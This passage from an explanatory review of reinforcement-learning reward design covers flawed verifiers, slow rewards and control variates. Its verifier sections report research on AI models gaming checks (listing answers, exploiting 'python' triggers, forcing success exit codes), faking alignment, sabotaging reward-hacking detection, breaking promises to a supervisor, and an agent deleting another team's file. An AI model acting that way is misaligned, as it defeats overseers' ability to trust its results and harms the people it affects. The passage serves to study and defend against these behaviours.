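A common trigger that accompanies wrong answers ruins training. In the first row, the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over without answering. A rare trigger that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear, because the model learns to answer correctly before it discovers the trigger. Triggers that accompany right answers become more common as those answers do, and learning then stalls as the verifier begins to accept everything.

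A developer could measure both numbers before training, but only for a known flaw and with a way to tell which answers are actually right. A flaw's effect also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that flaw did no harm. But accepting nearly correct answers lowered its accuracy at almost every margin, while it had only limited the other models.

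A loophole also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit this and learned almost normally. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten largely removed the ceilings, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

The main pattern held across three repeats and in a model with 32 billion parameters. All of these flaws were artificial, though, and the task was simple arithmetic. A real verifier may have many flaws at once, some of which depend on the question.

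### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier flaw that a designer could easily overlook. Its tasks describe several trains and say which go east and which go west. The model must find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many different rules can be correct, so the verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks that each gets the right direction, rather than comparing the rule with a stored one.

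A model can pass this check without finding a pattern by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on. Some models made the list look like a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has any one of several specific cars, chosen so that every eastbound train has at least one.

The remedy is to rename the trains and cars before checking. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 becomes train 7, but an answer that only lists train names fails. This needs no human judgment and adds little work because the program runs the same check on the same trains. Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the check with new names. The table covers the 250 hardest of their 1,000 tasks.

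| Model | Found a real rule | Passed with a shortcut | Would pass the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The ordinary check would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although that model almost never found a real rule. Shortcuts were rare on easy tasks, and higher reasoning effort produced more of them. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

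Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts by the models they classed as trained without verifiable rewards. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo-3 models trained on verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its ordinary score then kept climbing while its renamed score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. The flawed reward was therefore enough for the model to learn the shortcut,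 at least at this model size and on this kind of puzzle.

### Looking for bugs before training

Renaming works only after someone has noticed the loophole. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, suggests looking for loopholes in advance by fuzzing, a standard way to test software with many awkward inputs. A program generates wrong answers, such as one that contradicts itself or a function that prints the expected result without returning it. It then runs each answer through the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any answer that only the stricter one rejects points to a possible bug in the verifier under test.

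Ray wrote simple verifiers with deliberate bugs and fixed them one step at a time.

| Task | Check | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number in the text | 83% |
| | Requires a marked final answer | 23% |
| | Also rejects contradictory answers | 23% |
| | Also requires a close numerical match | 0% |
| Code | Accepts the expected text if the program prints it | 55% |
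| | Checks the value that the function returns | 26% |
| | Also runs hidden tests | 0% |

The order of the fixes matters when time is limited. Requiring a marked final answer removed most of the errors in arithmetic, and the check for contradictions added nothing after that. In a third task, where the model had to call a software tool, checking the values it passed to the tool helped most, cutting the rate from 75% to 37%.

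These percentages don't measure how often real verifiers fail, because Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong answers that would trigger them. The strict verifier's rate of 0% means only that it caught every case in this collection. In a small test of existing software, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rules of the task. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer formats, so it might reject right answers in practice.

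Simple optimizers found the bugs quickly. One repeatedly selected and altered answers from a fixed set of templates, guided only by the reward. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were right. With the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.76 and 76% of its answers were right. Random search found a loophole in the buggy verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray did not train a language model, and a real policy would have to produce answers that exploit the bugs itself before it could learn from them.

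*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers, because they receive the same reward of 1 as right answers. Someone has to check some of the answers independently, and the paper derives conditions under which such audits can correct the training.

### What a flawed check teaches beyond the task

A policy that learns to fool one verifier may also change how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on documents that described them or by describing them in its instructions. Then they trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these cheats worked there. One cheat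 was to end the program with an exit code that signals success before any test could fail.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

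Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. More surprisingly, when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehavior largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. Because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose vulnerable environments, the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often it does.

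A more general worry is that a model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It differs from reward hacking, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what the developers want, and a reward-seeking model can then behave well.

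Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what graders reward and what users prefer. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward one style of Python code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. This gap measures how strongly the model favors the style that graders reward. Comparing two opposite copies helps rule out that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

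They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only by using the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

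| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. The belief that changed its behavior was therefore that the grader rewarded honesty, and the model then kept its word because it expected a reward.

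These results don't show that flawed verifiers caused the change. They compare earlier and later stages of one run, and training with even a perfect grader could teach a model to pay attention to the grader. Experiments on models that other researchers had trained to cheat provide more direct evidence. On one measure of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points in its ordinary version and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training, apparently because it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

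### How often current agents cheat

Released agents also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat at an ordinary task. The table combines cheating rates from the tracker with rates from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

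| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

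The tests also count behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This met the stated goal but harmed others, much like the traffic policy that raised the average speed by blocking the ramp.

The rates do not establish that the reward is the cause. These models differ in size, training data, safety training and rewards, and rates can vary widely even among one developer's models, as they do among Google's. A low rate may also partly reflect an agent that recognizes a test. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and an agent could similarly avoid cheating when it recognizes a test for it.

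## Slow rewards: agents that train models, write software or recommend content

A computer can often check a mathematical answer in a moment, but other rewards take minutes, hours or weeks because a program has to run, a model has to train or people have to react. A slow reward lengthens training and can also change which behavior the policy learns.

### Timing the real thing

Large neural networks may not fit on one processor, so engineers divide their operations among several. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to choose the division. Their test networks had about 9,000 to 31,000 operations, which they first merged into 83 to 280 groups. The policy then assigned each group to an ordinary processor or to one of the graphics processors (GPUs), of which there were two or four.

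The researchers wanted to make each training step of the network as short as possible, so they used the measured step time as the reward instead of a proxy. A worker ran each proposed placement for ten steps, dropped the first because it tends to be slower, and averaged the rest. For a network that needs 4 seconds per step, one reward therefore takes about 40 seconds, far longer than the one second that Goldie and Mirhoseini later recommended.

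The search made up for this by running in parallel. It used as many as 20 controllers, each running a copy of the policy with 4 or 8 workers, and took 12 to 27 hours. At 40 seconds per reward, 80 workers could make at most 86,000 measurements in 12 hours, which would take a single worker 40 days.

The measured reward led to better placements than estimates did. Scotch, an established program for dividing up computations, estimates how long each operation takes and how much data moves between operations. On a translation network with four GPUs, Scotch's placement took 11.2 seconds per step, the experts' took 4.7 and the learned one took 3.9. Scotch also searches differently, so its estimates may explain only part of the gap.

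Such a search saves machine time overall only if engineers reuse the result often enough. Training the translation network in full took 166 hours with the learned placement and 230 with the experts' placement, a saving of 64 hours per run. If the search occupied 80 similar machines for 12 hours, it used 960 machine-hours, which about 15 training runs would recover.

The final goal is to train an accurate network quickly, and even this reward did not quite match it. On an image-recognition network, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their learned placement with a common method that puts a full copy of the network on each GPU and lets the copies update without waiting for each other. The common method was ahead at first because its steps were short, but the learned placement eventually overtook it because unsynchronized copies make less progress per step.

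### Square roots and failed runs

The reward was based on the square root of the running time, for two reasons. Early in training, the policy proposes many bad placements, and their measured times are noisy. Late in training, its placements are so similar that their times differ too little to guide learning. With the square root, the same reduction in time counts more among fast placements. Cutting a time from 4 seconds to 3 lowers the square root by 0.27, while cutting it from 100 seconds to 99 lowers it by 0.05. The researchers chose the square root because it worked better in practice and did not derive it from theory.

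Some placements cannot run because they need more memory than a device has. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave these a large fixed penalty, set by hand for each network. But sound placements also failed occasionally, perhaps because other jobs were using the same machines. Late in training, one such failure could cause a large update and undo what the policy had learned, so after 5,000 steps the program ignored every placement that failed to run.

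A fixed penalty also treats placements that almost work the same as those that are far from working, so Goldie and Mirhoseini later recommended a penalty that grows with the distance from a workable placement. Designers can instead block unworkable choices in advance, as the density limit did in chip layout, but then the program must also quickly compute which choices to block.

### Quick attempts crowd out slow ones

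In device placement, every attempt ran for ten steps, but attempts at other tasks vary much more in length. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trained a small language model to write programs for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. To compute the reward, the system runs the program, which trains another model, and then grades that model's predictions. A simple program may finish in under a second, while a better one may need far longer.

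Suppose one approach takes a minute and earns a reward of 0.5, and another takes ten minutes and earns 0.9. One worker runs each approach repeatedly. After ten minutes, the first worker has returned ten rewards that total 5, and the second has returned one reward of 0.9. A learner that updates on rewards as they arrive will push the policy toward the worse approach.

Yang and colleagues write the number of finished attempts at an action x in a period T as

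$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where π(x) is the probability that the policy chooses x and Δt_x is how long x takes. Their remedy is to multiply each attempt's update by its duration, which cancels Δt_x. In the example, the quick approach still totals 5, while the slow one now totals 0.9 × 10 = 9. In practice, they also divide by the average duration in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large.

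The tenfold bias in this example depends on keeping one worker on each approach. If workers instead pick an approach at random, with equal odds, whenever they're free, each completes an average of one quick attempt and half a slow one in the first ten minutes. Over many hours the two counts become nearly equal, so weighting by duration would favor the slow approach too much. But a policy in training doesn't stay fixed for many hours. Its first updates come mostly from quick attempts, and slow ones may hit a time limit and earn no reward.

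In the experiments, standard training drifted strongly toward fast programs. On a text-classification task, it soon produced only programs that ran in under a second. These used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and scored 0.64. With duration weighting, the policy also produced programs that used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, takes longer and scores higher. The weighting only partly corrected the drift, because average running times still tended to fall during training.

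The complete method trained a 3-billion-parameter model for one to three days per task on eight GPUs. Across 12 tasks, the model's best programs scored 22% better on average than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 that was not trained on the tasks. The comparison probably favors the small model, because its training reward was the same test-data score used to compare the two. The researchers also chose tasks on which the small model could already produce at least one valid program in 128 tries.

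### Getting more from each evaluation

When every evaluation is slow, learning only that an attempt failed is wasteful. A program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong folder gets no score, and neither does one that cannot load the data. On one task, which was to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the policy stopped using machine learning and instead wrote code that applied the competition's scoring formula to the test input and searched for the best-matching phrase. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward, because programs that tried to use the training data so often failed.

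They therefore gave partial credit. A program that produces no valid answer earns −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as importing its software libraries, loading the data or training a model. Completing five stages, for example, earns −9.5. A valid answer earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1, so partial credit can never exceed the reward for a working solution.

To detect the stages, a second copy of the language model, which is never trained, adds print statements to the program, and a simple text search looks for them in the output. If the policy itself wrote the print statements, it could earn partial credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. On the three tasks the researchers plotted, partial credit made average scores rise sooner. Without it, some runs never produced a valid program.

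*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to programs that come with a proof. The developer supplies a formal specification of what the program must do. A verifier breaks this into separate claims and tries to prove each one for every possible input. A plain reward would be 1 if all the claims hold and 0 otherwise, but the verifier also lists the claims it could not prove.

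The score for that list is a weighted average of the share of each kind of claim that the verifier proved. In code writing, claims about the final result have a weight of 1, and claims about safety, such as staying within the bounds of an array, have a weight of 0.5. If the verifier proves one of two result claims and all four safety claims, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.67. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. The program counts the claims before the attempt starts, so a policy cannot raise its score by adding trivial claims.

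The table shows the share of unseen tasks that a 35-billion-parameter model solved. Training with each reward used the same number of steps and the same number of graded attempts per step.

| Training | Adding a proof to finished code | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward made a large difference when the model had to write both parts, but little when the code already existed. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, because the graded reward can still rank those attempts.

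Partial credit helps only if some attempts get partway. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) rewarded a theorem-proving model each time it reduced the number of goals left to prove. With this reward, a model with 4 billion parameters took an average of 4.4 rounds of training to reach a 90% success rate, compared with 7.0 when only finished proofs counted. They also tried partial credit in software repair, rewarding each hidden test passed, but no early attempt passed any, so the extra reward was the same for all of them and had no effect.

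### Where the time goes

A faster reward speeds up training only if computing the reward takes much of the time, and for agents that repair software it often doesn't. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for 7,680 rollouts in which an agent read a project's code, edited it and submitted a fix. A rollout took 2,308 seconds on average (about 38 minutes), while computing its reward took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method.

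The paper's own method was the slowest of the three and took 7.2% of the total time, so even an instant reward would have saved only about 7%.

This allows a slower reward that tracks the real goal more closely. The usual way to check an agent's fix is to run the project's tests, but engineers must set up the right software for every project, and many projects lack usable tests. Dockerless replaces the tests with a language model that inspects the code. The model receives a known correct fix and the agent's fix, then writes two to four questions, such as whether the agent's fix could break other parts of the project. Other copies of the model search the project's files for answers, and the model then estimates the probability that the agent's fix is correct.

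Zeng and colleagues trained the same agent with each of three rewards. The table shows the share of real software issues each version fixed on two benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| Quicker model that doesn't inspect the project | 60.6% | 47.3% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% |

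The quicker model's reward produced no improvement, while Dockerless produced nearly as much as the tests did. All the gains were small, and on a third benchmark neither Dockerless nor the tests changed the result by more than half a point. To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues also needed test results from 3,700 issues in projects where the tests did run.

In theorem proving, checking a proof step can take much longer than generating it. Li and Shi report that their GPU generated a step in milliseconds, then sat idle for seconds while a CPU checked it, so the GPU was busy less than 10% of the time. A faster GPU would have made almost no difference, so they recommend running many checkers for each GPU.

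In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics questions without using the known answers. At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 128 questions. A chain of language models then translates each question and its most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and searches for a proof. Checking only the most common answer to each question means the system needs 128 checks per step instead of as many as 1,024.

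With a 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took about 100 seconds without checks. The proof checks added about 200 seconds when all the answers were new, and a large language model acting as judge would have added 80 seconds. But the system stores every result, so it can look up answers it has already checked.

This store saves more time when answers recur more often. The model went through 7,500 questions six times, in about 352 steps. These steps would take 9.8 hours without checks and 29 hours with 200 seconds of checks at every step. If every answer after the first pass were already in the store, the total would be 13 hours. Chen and colleagues report that the time per step moved toward 100 seconds, the time without checks, as training went on, but they give no total.

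They also measured how much fidelity improved with extra time. With up to 16 attempts at each proof, the limit they chose, the system confirmed 87.6% of the right answers to 500 test questions in 324 seconds. With up to 64 attempts, it confirmed 91.1% but took 656 seconds.

An answer may therefore be right even when the search fails, and the researchers had to decide what reward to give in that case. Rewarding the most common answer anyway was harmful, with an average score of 34.2% across nine benchmarks. Giving all eight answers zero, so that the model learned nothing from the question, led to 43.2%. The researchers' own rule, which slightly penalizes the unproved answer and rewards the better-supported of the remaining ones, reached 43.9%.

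### Waiting for the slowest worker

Parallel workers shorten the wait for a batch of rewards, but in the simplest arrangement the policy cannot update until the last worker has finished. Suppose 64 workers each run one rollout. Most rollouts take 10 minutes, but one in 20 takes an hour. The average rollout takes 12.5 minutes, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 takes an hour, so a batch takes 58 minutes on average and the workers are idle almost 80% of the time.

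The 2017 device-placement system reduced this waiting by dividing its workers into small groups, each with its own controller. A controller waited only for its own 4 or 8 workers before updating the shared policy. Having more workers per controller made each update more accurate but left more workers idle.

Fully asynchronous training removes the waiting. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* to train one agent on shopping, software repair, online research and model building, where rollouts differ greatly in length. Each worker puts its finished rollout in a queue and starts another. A separate program, the learner, takes 64 rollouts at a time from the queue, updates the policy and passes the new version to the workers. In the example above, this would allow an update every 12.5 minutes instead of every 58.

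The drawback is stale data, and the longest rollouts are the most outdated. The learner makes four or five updates during a one-hour rollout, so the policy that generated the rollout is several versions old by the time the learner uses it. The plain policy-gradient formula assumes that every rollout comes from the current policy.

The standard correction weights each choice by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that made it. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.25, the action counts half as much. Over a long rollout, the product of these ratios can become very large. If each of 100 choices has become 5% more likely, the product is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and that one rollout could dominate the update.

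Programs therefore usually apply the ratio to each word or word fragment and limit its effect. Chen and colleagues, for example, used limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Once the probability of a fragment that did well has risen by more than 20%, that fragment no longer pushes the policy to raise it further. The limits keep training stable, but they can also discard some of the useful information in a stale rollout. Since slow rollouts are the stalest, they may again have less influence than quick ones, even when every rollout reaches the learner.

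Luo and colleagues used asynchronous training for every method they trained, so their comparisons don't show how much the stale data cost.

### Outcomes that take two months

More machines and better scheduling cannot shorten delays that come from the outside world. An agent that phones a bank for a customer has to wait on hold, and it cannot repeat the call a million times. Li and Shi had such agents in mind but tested their methods only in simulation.

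Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to after two months, so the true reward for a recommendation arrives 60 days later. Clicks arrive at once, but a show that attracts clicks may not keep its listeners. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work at Spotify had shown large benefits from optimizing 60-day engagement instead of short-term results. But that approach needs 60 days of data, which a new show doesn't have.

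Recommending new shows is a bandit problem (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each choice earns its own reward and doesn't affect later situations. The program must recommend each new show to enough people to learn how good it is, without recommending bad shows for too long.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023), the shorter paper that introduced the method, uses each day's data to update a prediction of the final reward, a listener's 60-day total, so the system doesn't have to choose between rewarding clicks and waiting 60 days. The total becomes more predictable every day. Someone who has listened on most days of the first week will probably have a high total, while someone who hasn't returned after a month probably won't.

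The program uses older shows, for which all 60 days of engagement are known, to learn how engagement on each day relates to engagement on every other day. For a new show, it combines this pattern with the days observed so far to estimate the show's average reward and how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose the average listener plays a typical show on 10 of the 60 days, this figure varies between shows with a standard deviation of 4 days, and a show's first-week engagement has a correlation of 0.8 with its 60-day result. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, the estimate rises to 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days, and the uncertainty falls from 4 days to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4. If the correlation reaches 0.95 after a month, the uncertainty falls to 1.2. A program that treated the first week as a perfect proxy would predict 14 days with no uncertainty, and might stop testing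 other shows too soon.

The program chooses each recommendation by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. It draws a random value for each show from that show's current range of plausible values, and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose show A has an estimate of 12 days with an uncertainty of 1, and show B has an estimate of 10 days with an uncertainty of 3. B then wins about 26% of the draws, so the program keeps testing it. As B's uncertainty shrinks, B wins more often if it turns out to be good and hardly ever if it doesn't.

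Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on the regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best show. The bound depends on how much information the early data carry about the final reward. It is the ordinary bound for delayed rewards if they carry none, but if they carry a lot, the expected regret is small even before the first 60-day result arrives.

McDonald and colleagues found that the method did substantially better on podcast data than either optimizing a short-term proxy or waiting for the full outcome. Spotify then compared recommendations with and without the progressive predictions in a live experiment, and Zhang and colleagues report a significant benefit. The method is now a core part of a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people.

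The method relies on new shows following the pattern of old ones. If a new kind of show, such as a daily series that ends after two weeks, attracts strong early listening and then loses its audience, the early estimates will be too high until there are 60 days of data on enough such shows. The mathematical model also assumes that people who receive a recommendation on different days respond the same way on average, which may not hold around holidays. Two months of listening is also a proxy for satisfaction, though a much closer one than a click.

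## Combining a cheap reward with a few true measurements

The podcast recommender combined early listening data with a result that takes two months to arrive. Many designers can likewise measure the true objective, but only rarely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats this as part of a problem it calls scalable oversight.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. If visible dirt were the only signal, the robot could earn full reward by hiding a mess under the rug. Occasional inspections would reveal that this signal had stopped tracking real cleanliness.

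The paper describes one version of the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well in all of them. Learning from the scored attempts alone would be very slow, so the paper proposes testing whether a system that sees the reward on a random 10% of attempts can learn nearly as fast as one that sees it on all of them.

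*MemReward* (2026) reports a similar test with language models. It used true rewards for 20% of the answers, and a neural network predicted the rewards for the rest from similar answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.6% of the performance it had with true rewards throughout, and one with 3 billion reached 97.3%. But a model trained this way still learns from the predicted rewards, including any that are wrong.

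### Canceling noise with cheap samples

A measurement that is easy to make can also reduce the noise in one that is harder to make, without replacing it. Suppose a robot averages 12 points over four real attempts, so few that some of the score may be luck. The designers repeat the four attempts in a rough simulator, where they average 7, while thousands of other simulated attempts by the same policy average 5. The four attempts were therefore lucky by 2 points in the simulator. If real scores typically change by half a point for every simulated point, about 1 point of the real average was luck, and 11 is a better estimate.

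Even a large constant error in the simulator's scores does not change the correction. If the simulator added 100 points to every score, the two averages would be 107 and 105, and the correction would still be 1.

Statisticians call the simulated score a control variate. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) used one to estimate the value of actions in small problems, and Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, extended the idea to policy gradients. Their estimator is

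$$Z = X_{\text{true}} + c\,(X_{\text{cheap}} - \mu_{\text{cheap}})$$

X_true is a true rollout's contribution to the policy gradient, X_cheap is the same quantity from a matching cheap rollout, and μ_cheap is the average of X_cheap over many cheap rollouts. For any fixed c, the correction averages to zero, so Z has the same average as X_true. The policy therefore still learns to maximize the true objective, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

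The choice of c determines how much noise remains. The variance of Z is

$$\text{Var}(X_{\text{true}}) + 2c\,\text{Cov}(X_{\text{true}}, X_{\text{cheap}}) + c^2\,\text{Var}(X_{\text{cheap}})$$

The variance is smallest when c = −Cov(X_true, X_cheap)/Var(X_cheap), which was −0.5 in the example. It is then 1 − ρ² times the variance of X_true, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between X_true and X_cheap.

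| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Equivalent increase in true samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 times |

The table assumes there are enough rollouts scored with the cheap reward to know its average exactly. With 100 of these rollouts for every true measurement and a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 19.8% instead of 19%.

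Because the formula squares ρ, a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same strength. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues made the cheap reward the exact negative of the true one. A policy trained only on the cheap reward would learn to do the opposite of the task, but the control variate could still help because c changes sign.

To get a high correlation, the program has to match the rollouts. Each update has four steps:

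1. Run a few true rollouts, recording the starting states and the random numbers used to choose actions.
2. Run matching cheap rollouts with the same starting states and random numbers.
3. Run many more cheap rollouts independently to estimate their average.
4. Estimate c from the matched pairs and update the policy with the corrected gradient.

This requires a simulator that can start from any given state. Liu and colleagues left out one standard test robot because they couldn't reliably reset the contact forces on its body.

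They tested the method on three other simulated robots. The "true" simulator had between half and five times the gravity or friction of the cheap one. On two of the robots, the method beat training on true data alone in all eight cases where the change was at most twofold. With a fivefold change, the correlation dropped sharply and the benefit disappeared. On the third robot, training on cheap data alone did significant harm. The control variate made little difference there, except at five times the friction, where training became somewhat unstable.

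### From simulated robots to a real arm

In October 2026, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues adapted the method to PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that is standard for training robots in simulation, in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*. When they changed only the algorithm, the correction usually increased the variance, sometimes more than a thousandfold, because c was estimated from so little data.

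Their version restarts the matching low-compute rollouts from recorded true states at regular intervals, so that the pairs don't diverge. It applies the correction only when the pairs show a clear correlation and the variance falls. Otherwise, it updates the policy on true data alone. The restarts can introduce some bias, so the correction is no longer strictly guaranteed to average zero.

The hardest simulated task was to make a humanoid walk on rough ground. At the three smallest data budgets, the method matched or exceeded policies trained with 16 times as much true data. Across four tasks and four budgets, it beat training on true data alone in 14 of 16 cases and was never clearly worse. On a four-legged robot, where policies trained in the low-compute simulator already worked well, methods that trained directly on that simulator's data gained more than this one.

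Liu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, with only four real attempts per update and 320 in total. The starting policy, trained in simulation, succeeded 40% of the time on the real arm. Training with the control variate raised this to 91.7%, while training on the same number of real attempts without simulator data raised it to 55%. Each method had only three runs, but the worst run with simulator data (90%) beat the best run without it (70%).

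The correlation between simulation and reality was only about 0.17 for individual steps, because the arm tended to grasp the cube earlier in simulation. For whole attempts it was about 0.6, which by the formula leaves 64% of the variance instead of 97%.

If cheap rollouts also cost something, the designer has to divide the budget. When a true rollout costs w times as much as a cheap one, the best number of cheap rollouts per true one is

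$$\sqrt{w\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose a true rollout uses 10 units of the budget and a cheap one uses 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the best ratio of cheap to true rollouts is 6.5, so a budget of 100 should go to about 6 true rollouts and 40 cheap ones. The variance is then 48% lower than with 10 true rollouts alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the ratio falls just below 1 and the cheap rollouts aren't worth running.

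If the easily computed measurement is wrong for the behavior the policy is moving toward, the correlation falls there and the method loses its advantage, but the method doesn't steer the policy toward the error. The main danger is an outdated c. If the two quantities have equal variance and c is set for a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation drops to zero, the variance is 1.81 times what it would be without the correction until the program adjusts c or stops using the correction. The method also needs new true measurements for every update. If each of the arm's 320 attempts had taken a day to score, one after another, training would have lasted most of a year.

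### Starting in a cheap simulator

A simpler approach is to train first on a measurement that takes little compute and finish on the true one. The first measurement does influence the policy early in training.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated call center. Every half hour, the policy decides which staff answer calls and which do back-office work. The reward penalizes long waits, abandoned calls, overworked staff and unfinished tasks. When the policy was trained directly in the simulator, the reward leveled off after about 80 runs, or 116 seconds.

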